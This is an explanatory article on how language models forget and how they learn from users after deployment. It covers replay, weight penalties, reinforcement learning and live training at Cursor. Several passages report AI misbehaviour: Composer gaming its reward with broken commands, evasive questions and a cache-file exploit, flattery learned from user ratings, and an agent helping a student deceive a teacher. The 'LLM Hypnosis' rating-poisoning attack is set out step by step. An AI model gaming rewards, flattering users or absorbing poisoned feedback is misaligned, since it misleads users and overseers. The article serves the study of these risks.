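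The network lacks an input that identifies the current task. Suppose we add an input c that is +1 during A and −1 during B, and let the effective weight be w₁ + w₂c. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the effective weight is 1 on A and −1 on B, and both losses are zero.

The network can even reach this solution by learning the tasks one after the other. If both weights start at 0, one step on A moves each of them to 0.5, which solves A. One step on B then lowers w₁ to 0 and raises w₂ to 1. A depends only on the sum of the two weights, which stays at 1, so learning B does A no harm. In general, a step on B changes the effective weight on A by

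−ηg(1 + c(A)c(B))

where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of B's loss with respect to B's own effective weight. With marks of +1 and −1, the bracket is zero. If both tasks have the mark +1, the bracket is 2 and B overwrites A.

Retention can therefore depend on whether the network represents which context it is in. When the trainers ask for short sentences, the assistant can keep that lesson out of the annual accounts only if something in its input distinguishes the two kinds of work. But when the bracket is zero, learning B can't help with A either, and the assistant has to carry the £40 rule over from the accounts team's work to the trainers' quiz. So it needs contexts that are separate for some lessons and shared for others. Nobody sets c by hand in a model with billions of weights, so the model has to learn these distinctions itself.

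### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the researchers trained an adapter and merged it into the main weights before starting on the next, so training on each new fact changed the weights that stored the earlier facts.

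Most of the facts contradicted ordinary knowledge, which made them hard to guess. The untrained model answered 4% of the test questions correctly, and 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt. Those figures use lenient grading, which accepts an answer that merely states the fact. Strict grading requires the right conclusion, for example that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

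The researchers compared repeating the same statement in two formats with teaching from 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge. After all 20 lessons, the model's strict accuracy on questions about the first 19 facts was 1% with repetition and 46% with varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the results were 2.9% and 36.8%.

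In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, choosing the teaching method separately for the first fact and the later ones. They traced the difference to how the later facts were taught.

| Original fact taught by | Accuracy after ten repeated-statement lessons | Accuracy after ten varied lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
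| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

This suggests that whether the firm's model retains the £40 rule could depend more on how the firm teaches next month's lessons than on how it taught the rule. The reason is less certain. Repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training for the same number of steps on varied examples, so varied lessons may do less damage partly because they change the weights less.

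Even the better method did much worse than putting the facts in the prompt. On questions that required the model to apply a fact or combine it with other knowledge, it scored 45.6% from its weights alone. A model that had been through all 20 varied lessons scored 77.4% with the relevant facts back in its prompt. For isolated facts, the evidence so far favors written memory over weight updates.

The lessons also harmed abilities unrelated to the facts. On 100 questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and following a format, the model's average score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after the 20 varied lessons. It also became worse at using a new fact supplied in the prompt. Few firms would accept that much loss of general ability to teach a model 20 facts. However, each lesson was a separate training run on one fact alone. A nightly batch drawn from all three departments would be less one-sided,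 and a larger model might have more room for new facts.

### Knowledge the model has but can't reach

A model that gives the wrong answer may still have the right one in its weights. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model taught by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact. Learning the fact had raised the probability that the model gave to a plain statement of it, and a median of 69% of that rise, measured on a logarithmic scale, remained after the last lesson. About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later. The model seemed to be recalling later facts in place of the earlier one, although a raised probability doesn't prove that the right answer can be recovered.

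In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, followed by questions about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the original ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers were able to recover the lost answers.

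To test whether the model had lost the old knowledge, the researchers retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't include the test answers, so the model could give them only if its weights still held them. When retrained this way after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, it scored nearly 100%. When retrained at the end of that training, it scored 96%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost mostly "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to that kind of question. During those first 150 steps, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, as they do in the one-weight example.

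The distinction matters less to users than to engineers. If the assistant leaves the £40 limit out of the quiz, the trainers don't care whether a refresher could have revived it. For engineers, though, a refresher takes less work than teaching everything again, and it can restore lessons it doesn't include. The biographies were an easy case, since every question had the same form and the old and new people were unrelated. A new rule that contradicts an old one is harder, because the model can't keep both equally available.

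### Replaying old data

The oldest remedy, replay, mixes examples from earlier tasks into each new batch so that the loss covers both old and new tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that keeping 20% of the old data let their model recover its performance on the old questions. Replay doesn't require knowing which weights matter for the earlier tasks. It can also teach the model to tell the contexts apart, because every batch contains examples of each.

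The firm would have to keep the old data, though, including payroll records and private conversations that it may want or be required to delete. Each night's training also gets longer unless it replays only recent examples, as Kongsilp's did, in which case it leaves out the rule from day 3. Old examples can also be out of date. If the firm raises its limit to £45, replaying the previous month's examples will teach the assistant the old £40 limit again.

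### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation in 2017 as a way to protect old knowledge without storing old data. The network trains on the new task with an extra term in its loss:

L(θ) = L(new)(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F(i) [θ(i) − θ*(i)]²

Here θ*(i) is the value of weight i after the old task, and F(i) estimates how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. F(i) is usually the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to the weight. The developer chooses the constant λ, and a larger value protects the old task more. Each weight behaves as if a spring connected it to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task.

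In the one-weight example, a penalty can only produce a compromise between A and B. If F is 2, the curvature of A's loss, the best value is w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). Setting λ to 3 gives w = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. With two weights and the context mark, the method keeps A perfectly but learns B imperfectly. A's loss depends only on the sum of the weights, but the method penalizes any change to either weight. With λ at 1, the loss on B is still about 0.11 at the end of training, although a perfect solution exists.

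The method also has to store θ* and F, so a model with 8 billion weights needs another 16 billion numbers. As tasks accumulate, the method holds more of the weights tightly near their old values, which leaves the model less freedom to learn the next task.

*Geometry Conflict* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these remedies on recent models. It trained Qwen3 models on 14 subjects, with 1,000 examples of each, and tested them on all 14 at the end. For replay, it used FOREVER, which revisits old data on a schedule inspired by human forgetting curves.

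| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects together | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| One after another, unprotected | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| One after another, with elastic weight consolidation | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| One after another, with replay | 59.6% | 66.5% |

Learning the subjects in turn lowered the average score by 8 to 10 points, and the two remedies recovered between about two-fifths and three-quarters of that. Losses on individual benchmarks can be larger than the average. In a separate test, the 14-billion-weight model learned mathematics and programming in turn. It scored 66.2% on MATH-500, a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 87.8% for joint training. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, sequential training did slightly better, with 95.8% compared with 92.1%.

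### Keeping lessons in separate weights

A developer can also prevent overwriting by giving each task its own adapter, which is how the firm ended up with three separate assistants. Every adapter takes up storage, and the software has to choose the right one for each request. For the quiz on expenses, the software would have to combine the trainers' adapter with the accounts team's.

A less drastic method keeps one set of weights but tries to make successive updates use different directions, as the marks +1 and −1 did in the two-weight example. O'Neill and colleagues tested a version called O-LoRA, which penalises overlap between each new adapter and the earlier ones. It reduced the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required the model to use earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, too little to establish a benefit. The overlap was already less than 1% of the maximum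 without the penalty, so it probably wasn't causing most of the forgetting.

Zheng and colleagues had more success by freezing the lowest layers, the ones that process the input first. In their biography experiment, this raised accuracy after sequential training from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that didn't use stored data reached at most 22%. Merging checkpoints is not a dependable alternative, since *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that it didn't fix forgetting even with only two networks. However, a frozen layer can't learn, and the firm might one day need the assistant to read its input in a new way.

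### Why the size of an update is a poor guide

Wang and colleagues found that how far a model's weights move only partly predicts how much it forgets, so capping that distance may not be enough to control forgetting. Across several model sizes and training methods, the rank correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.48, where 1 would mean that larger updates always came with more forgetting.

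They therefore also measured which directions an update acts on. If Δ is the matrix of changes in one layer, C = ΔᵀΔ records how strongly the update responds to each direction in the layer's input. After expressing two such matrices in the same coordinates, as B₁ and B₂, they define geometry conflict as

γ = [tr B₁ + tr B₂ − 2 tr (B₁^½ B₂ B₁^½)^½] / (tr B₁ + tr B₂)

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal and so measures an update's total strength. The value is 0 if the two updates act on the same directions with the same strength, and 1 if they have no directions in common.

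Comparing the updates for different tasks worked poorly, with a correlation of 0.30. Comparing them with the total change the model had already undergone worked better, with a correlation of 0.59, and this correlation rose from 0.16 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the 14-billion-weight model. An update that was harmless in January might therefore do damage in June, because the model has changed since then. Wang and colleagues used the measure to control how strongly a merging method corrects each layer, and came within 2 points of joint training on the two models in the table.

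The measure can't fully explain forgetting, because it ignores the sign of an update. In the one-weight example, the updates for A and B are exact opposites, but C is the same for both, so their geometry conflict is zero. Comparing gradients would catch that case, and Wang and colleagues treat gradient conflict as a separate cause of trouble. The correlation also doesn't establish that mismatched directions cause forgetting. It weakened when the researchers used replay or merging, partly because there was less forgetting to explain.

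### Parts that change at different speeds

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) propose changing the network itself. In the usual design of language models, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, don't change after release. The usual design has no parts that update at a rate between these two.

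Their continuum memory system replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C follows the rule

θ(i+1) = θ(i) − Σ η(t) f(θ(t); x(t)) when i is a multiple of C, and θ(i+1) = θ(i) otherwise

where the sum runs over the inputs x(t) since the last update and f is the correction that the training method computes for each. A fast block adapts quickly and soon forgets. A slow block waits, adds up the corrections from the whole interval and then moves once. The researchers combine this memory with a component that learns how to modify itself, and call the resulting model Hope.

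According to Behrouz and colleagues, forgetting becomes less likely because a slower block may keep knowledge that a fast one loses. In some versions of the design, the slower blocks also help set the fast blocks' starting values, so the fast blocks can regain lost knowledge. A slow block that updates once a month also has the advantage of learning from the month's accounts, programming and training in the same step, much as it would in joint training.

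That protection doesn't reach back beyond the interval, and a slow block will eventually overwrite old knowledge too. It can also preserve only the lessons it has absorbed, and a single expenses rule might have little effect on a sum that covers a whole month. In one version, the fast blocks return to their starting values at the end of each context, which deliberately discards anything the slower levels haven't picked up.

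The extra computation may be modest, because only the blocks due for an update change at any moment. Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning a new language, learning new categories one group at a time, and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. They report promising results, but none of these tests resembles months of mixed office work.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The choice of training data may matter as much as the design of the network. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by training a model on one skill and measuring its average loss of accuracy on others. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, with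 the popular method GRPO used for reinforcement learning.

| Skill trained | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means that the other skills improved slightly. Supervised training did less damage to Qwen 2.5 7B, but it still lowered that model's scores on the other skills by between 5.6 and 29.2 points, while GRPO barely lowered them.

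Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern and proposed an explanation. A question usually has many acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on ones that the model was already likely to give. They measured the change in the model's answers on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

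where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the old and new models give to answer y. Suppose a model answers "4" half the time and "four" half the time when someone asks for 2 + 2. A reward for correctness accepts both, so the probabilities needn't change and the divergence can stay at 0. A teacher who always writes "four" might push that answer to 99%, which gives a divergence of 1.6, although the model has learned no arithmetic.

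In a small image-recognition experiment, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the small network's answers least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend less on the algorithm than on the answers it leads the model to learn.

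Chen and colleagues also attribute the benefit to training on the model's own answers, but they found that the divergence didn't always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that the divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting, and suggests that reinforcement learning preserves more of the internal circuits behind old abilities. The answers also have to be recent. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on correct answers it had written before training, it still forgot a lot. When it wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and did about as well on the new task as a model given ordinary supervised training, or better. A system that updates every night could follow a similar schedule.

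Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that a teacher's style alone can cause errors in a simple model that gives one of two answers and has several wordings for each. Each wording's score has one part for meaning and another for style, and the model outputs the wording with the highest score. If the teacher nearly always expresses "no" the same way but expresses "yes" in many ways, training raises the style score of that one "no" wording, which can then beat every wording of "yes" on some inputs where "yes" is right. Under the conditions of the proof, a model that starts with no errors makes some on both the old and the new task during a limited period of this training, but makes none with reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that the reward is always accurate and that the model can compute its average reward exactly, and neither would be true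 in a busy office.

Reinforcement learning is a limited remedy because the model can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives, and it would be very unlikely to guess a £40 limit. One way around this is to have a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt (the teacher) correct the answers of a copy without it (the student). O'Neill and colleagues tried this in the 20-fact experiment. The student kept 27% or 31% of the earlier facts, depending on the form of the loss, when the teacher corrected its answers, compared with 13% when it studied answers the teacher had written in advance. Ordinary supervised training on varied examples still did better, at 46%. Learning from its own answers may therefore help an assistant more when it is improving a skill than when it is memorising a rule.

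Reinforcement learning can also be slower than supervised training, as *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* found when teaching a new task to a model with 3 billion weights. Supervised training doesn't always do worse at preserving old abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model that learned from a larger Qwen model's answers beat the reinforcement-learning models on a test of difficult science questions, while a Gemma model that learned from the same answers forgot much more. The paper attributes this to how well the larger model's answers suited each smaller model. Reinforcement learning still causes some interference. *TSRL* (2026) cites a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach several subjects in turn and has to remove overlapping prompts between stages. The defender that Fallah and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning also did somewhat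 worse on earlier scenarios.

Low forgetting is only part of what a firm wants, since an assistant that learned nothing would also forget nothing. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out that a model can keep its old skills and still end up worse than one trained on everything together, because it may learn the new tasks less well or fail to use what it learned on one task to help with another.

### When a network stops learning

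After very long training, a network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Even if it keeps its old knowledge, it may take much longer than a fresh network to master a new task, or never master it.

One cause is units that stop responding. Many networks use units with the output

max(0, wx + b)

where x is the input and w and b are weights. If training makes wx + b negative for every input the unit receives, the output is always 0. Small changes to w and b then make no difference to it, so the gradient is 0 and the unit stops learning. Suppose that 0.1% of the working units stop in this way with each new task. After 1,000 tasks, only 37% would still be able to learn. Another cause is that weights can become very large. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.01 by a tenth, but changes a weight of 10 by only one part in 10,000.

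Developers can reset units that contribute little, or keep pulling the weights towards small values. Both can erase knowledge, since a unit idle for months may hold the rule for the firm's year-end accounts. Measures against forgetting can instead hinder new learning. The penalties in elastic weight consolidation protect old knowledge by making weights harder to change, and a system that protected everything it knew would have trouble learning the new expenses limit.

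The 20-fact experiment and the sequences of 14 subjects were much too short to reveal this problem. A developer could test for it by teaching the same new lesson to the current assistant and to its release checkpoint, then comparing how quickly each learns it. If the current assistant needs many more examples, it has become harder to teach, even if it still correctly answers every question about what it learned earlier.

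## What happens when current systems learn from their users

Researchers who study forgetting mostly train small models on data they have prepared themselves. But companies have for years used customers' behaviour to update models that choose advertisements and recommend videos, and more recently models that write code.

### Predicting the next click

A simple advertising model estimates the probability p that a person will click on an advertisement:

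p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the person, the advertisement and the page, w is the list of weights, and w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The service shows the advertisement and records y, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It then changes the weights:

w(new) = w + η(y − p)x

If the model predicted a 2% chance of a click and the person clicked, y − p is 0.98, and the update raises its predictions for similar cases. If the person didn't click, y − p is −0.02, and the update lowers them slightly. This is ordinary gradient descent with a batch size of one.

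Such a narrow target makes live updates practical. The right answer arrives within seconds, and nobody has to judge it. A busy service collects so many answers that one unusual user makes little difference. An engineer can test new weights by checking whether they predict the next hour's clicks better than the old ones, and a mistake usually results in nothing worse than a badly chosen advertisement. Forgetting can even help, because users' tastes may have changed since last year.

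But these models provide little evidence about whether a system can keep its character, because a model that produces one number has no manner or values to keep. If all its weights changed overnight and its predictions stayed as accurate, nobody would lose anything. After a similar change, an assistant could pass the same tests as before and still treat people quite differently.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

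*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a language model with a job almost as narrow. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so it has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to decide this, which scored each case on 11 features and skipped suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the main model to make that decision itself.

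Jain gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size. To increase the average reward J, training uses

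∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

where s is the state of the code, a is what the model does, R is the reward, π is the probability the model gives to that action, and E is the average over the current model's actions. Accepted suggestions become more likely in similar code, and rejected ones become less likely. The formula holds only for actions taken by the model in training, so after each update Cursor has to give users the new checkpoint and collect fresh data. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

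The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Even a target as simple as acceptance rate can mislead. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

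### Composer and its clarifying questions

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, works on whole tasks, so its reward is harder to define. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they train Composer on real use because the person who directs the work is much harder to simulate than a computer, and live data removes the errors that a simulated person would introduce.

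The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With live training, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the company measured them itself and reported no margins of error. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

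Composer found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. It issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave it no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The developers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

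Tab's reward also let the model do nothing without penalty, which improved the product because programmers can easily continue without a suggestion. But they gave Composer a task because they wanted it done. An incentive that suits one job can therefore be wrong for another, which would be a problem for a firm that trained one assistant on several jobs with the same reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, provided the reward captures what users want, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. Models also cheat in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the developers removed a feature from a program and asked the model to write it again. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Unlike the clarifying questions, which went to customers,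 this exploit took place in a training environment.

Live training will also become slower if tasks get longer. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works alone for half a day may get feedback from its user only once. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The published results on live training all date from before the purchase.

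### From records to lessons to weights

Many settings have no convenient measure like an accepted edit. The software may return only text, such as an error message. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no reward and test it on two small puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid.

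Each round of the method has four steps:

1. The deployed model plays, and the software records its moves and the game's replies.
2. The model reads the records one at a time and writes general lessons, adding each to a list. A lesson might be that squares marked H end the game.
3. A frozen teacher with the lessons in its prompt corrects a student without them, as in one version of the 20-fact experiment. The student continues from points in recorded games, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
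4. The updated model goes back to the users and collects new records.

For the third step, the loss is

L = (1/|y|) Σ KL(π(· | x, y(<t)) ‖ π_T(· | e, x, y(<t)))

where x is the game so far, y is the student's answer, |y| is its length in tokens, e is the list of lessons, and π and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token. The sum runs over every token in the answer. The student writes y itself, which helps to preserve its other abilities, as in the experiments on reinforcement learning and forgetting.

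Without any experience, the two models in the table won 7.3% and 7.5% of their games.

| Model and game | Experience used | Wins with it in the prompt | Wins after training it into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Lessons from Qwen3-4B | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Raw records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Its own lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |

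Lessons worked better when trained into the weights than when placed in the prompt. Training on raw records had almost no effect. The comparison is slightly biased towards the weights, because each list of lessons came from at most 50 games, while each round of training drew on at least 1,280. The method also caused little forgetting. The smaller model kept most of its ability to follow unrelated instructions, while a version trained on answers written by the teacher got steadily worse at following them.

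The smaller model learned more from its own lessons than from those of a larger related model. Tablan and colleagues found the opposite with the banking agent, where Mistral Large did best with Claude's notes. Dong and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may record strategies that a weaker one can't carry out. The banking notes were mostly about policies and procedures, which any model able to read them could follow. Whether copies can use each other's experience may therefore depend on how similar their abilities are.

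These games are much simpler than office work. The model always gets correct feedback on whether it fell into a hole, but one person at a firm might tell an assistant that the limit is £40 and another that it is £45. The method also keeps every lesson the model writes, so a wrong conclusion could go into the weights along with the right ones.

### How far a correction should reach

People often combine corrections, preferences and new requests in one message. Suppose the trainers ask for a quiz with ten questions and the assistant writes twelve. They reply that they asked for ten, that they would like examples from the canteen, and that they also need a meeting room. The first point is a correction, the second is a preference about this quiz, and the third is a separate request. Training the assistant on the whole message could make it use canteen examples in every quiz.

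*Different Feedback, Different Updates* presents a method, SLIFT, that separates these points before it trains on them. The unmodified model first splits the message into parts. It then compares each part, c, with the set V(x) of answers that fully satisfy the original task x, and asks which of those answers also satisfy c:

- If all of them do, c is a "Fix". A valid quiz must have ten questions, because the trainers asked for ten.
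- If only some do, c is a "Spec". A quiz about the canteen is valid, but so is one about hotels.
- If c is unclear, conflicts with the task or asks for something else, it is "Null", and the method learns nothing from it.

Two adapters then learn different things. The Generalist learns from the Fixes, which become part of the model's default behaviour. Its loss includes a term that keeps it close to what the original model would have written without feedback. The Specialist takes the task and the Generalist's answer as input, and either leaves the answer alone or outputs the changes to make. The Generalist then makes at most one revision. This limits a preference to the cases where the Specialist predicts that it applies.

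The researchers tested the method on new requests after training it on simulated users' feedback. These are average scores out of 100.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Best method that retrieved old conversations | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Best memory software | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| SDPO, which learns from the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
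| Generalist and Specialist | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Old conversations did not help here, although transcripts helped greatly in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, where the tasks came from one environment. Part of SLIFT's advantage comes from separating Fixes and Specs. When the researchers sent both through the same adapter, the larger model's score fell from 53.2 to 51.1. Teaching the Specialist when to do nothing was also important. After training on real conversations, the larger model's accuracy on a separate instruction-following test was 69.7% with examples of answers to leave alone and 57.6% without them.

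Real users were much harder to learn from than simulated ones. The researchers had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on. It found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. In the real conversations, about a fifth of the parts were Fixes and nearly two-fifths were Null. Training the larger model on 15,000 examples from these conversations raised its win rate against the original answers by only about one point. Experiments that rely on simulated users may therefore make learning from conversation look much easier than it is.

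SLIFT can limit a lesson to certain tasks, but it has no separate step to check that a correction is true. It could classify the accounts team's mistake about hotel bills as a Fix and make it part of the default.

### A student who wants the help to go unnoticed

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, designed a system that updates a personal agent while people use it. A separate model reads each user's next message and votes several times on whether the agent's last action was good, bad or unclear. The majority vote becomes a reward of 1, −1 or 0. If the message also explains what was wrong, for example that the agent should have checked a file first, the separate model turns this into a short hint. A copy of the agent with the hint in its prompt then acts as a teacher. The two signals go into one loss:

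L = w₁L(reward) + w₂L(hint)

where w₁ and w₂ set how much each signal counts. Rewards are available more often, but hints give more information about what to change. Hints can also destabilise training if they push the agent towards answers it would almost never give. When there are several, the system chooses the one whose teacher agrees best with the agent's own likely next tokens. The agent goes on answering people while the training runs.

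To test the system, the researchers simulated users from different professions who all used the agent at once. One was the student whose homework had to show no obvious signs of AI writing. The agent adapted to each user's preferences within about 10 sessions, faster than methods that relied on memory or stored skills.

The student may simply dislike stock phrases and bulleted lists, as many people do. But if the student wants to pass the work off as their own, the agent is learning to help deceive a teacher who never gives it feedback. The training system can't distinguish these cases using only the student's reactions. To test whether such training affects an agent's honesty more widely, researchers could give the old and new checkpoints unrelated tasks in which a false report would please the user, then compare their answers.

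### When pleasing people becomes the goal

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and withdrew it within days. Although this was a batch release, it showed the risk of tying the reward too closely to users' approval. OpenAI later said that users' ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off.

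A small preference among users can change a model a great deal. Suppose training maximises the average rating, with a penalty β on the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy is then

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is its average rating, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Imagine that a model flatters people 1% of the time, that 70% of users approve of flattering answers and 60% approve of honest ones. With β at 0.02, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁵, or about 148, and the model ends up flattering people 60% of the time. Most users liked the honest answer too, but the training responded only to the difference.

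A model might also learn to manipulate only the users who respond well to it. Suppose 5% of users give high ratings to an assistant that tells them they are always right, while everyone else marks it down. Flattering everyone would lower the average rating, but flattering only that 5% would raise it, if the model could recognise them from how they write. Developers who tested the model with typical users would probably miss the problem. The model's character would depend on who was using it, even though every copy had the same weights.

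Friendly feedback may also be risky because it can leave drift that has already begun uncorrected. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can gradually become misaligned through repeated training on its own outputs, without any harmful intent from users. In one of its experiments, a model updates continuously on reactions from simulated users. One of these users, an encouraging learner, gives the model no reason to become harmful but also never corrects it, since this user gives only positive feedback, accepts refusals and never asks for changes.

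### How one user's votes can change everyone's answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can make a model more likely to state a falsehood by rating its answers, even though the model writes them. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that an invented animal called a wag lives in African jungles or that no such species exists. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the model makes the false statement and a thumbs-down when it doesn't. After the developer trains on these ratings, the model is more likely to make the false statement even when the prompt doesn't mention a coin.

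The coin matters because training has the most effect when the model is undecided. In the simplest case, the model chooses between two answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can reward the false answer only when the model gives it, which is a share p of attempts, and each reward raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. The total effect is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.01.

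The researchers simulated the attack on a model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose the false statement about the animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin prompt. The rate of false financial news rose from 34% to 80.7%. The attack also taught the model to write code that skips a security check when connecting to a website, which it did in 60% of open-ended programming answers.

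The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the attack because nearly all of it concerns other subjects. For the same reason, an honest lesson that only the accounts team teaches might survive among thousands about programming. The result weakens the earlier worry that averaging would dilute rare lessons, at least when the developer trains on every example instead of averaging them all into one small step.

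The attack has limits. When the researchers asked an open-ended question about what a wag was, the model usually went back to its original answer. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Teaching it a bad coding habit was easier, probably because it already knew how to write the insecure version. A different training method, DPO, produced much smaller effects: 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The researchers used small open models and did not attack a commercial service, whose filters might notice hundreds of ratings from one person about an unknown animal.

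### What is different since Tay

The coin prompt at first works like Tay's "repeat after me" command, because the attacker supplies the sentence and the model repeats it. The rating then turns the repetition into a lasting change, which can affect people who have never seen the attacker's messages. In this respect, a system that really learns from its users is more exposed than Tay may ever have been.

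Developers also have better protection than Microsoft seems to have had in 2016. They can learn from both what people do with an answer and what they say about it, separate corrections from passing preferences, and compare a new checkpoint with the old one before releasing it. Cursor makes this comparison every few hours. But such comparisons catch only the faults they test for. The models that Hillel and colleagues corrupted did about as well on general-knowledge questions as before, so a release test based on general ability would probably have missed the corruption.

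## Whether many running copies can share what they learn

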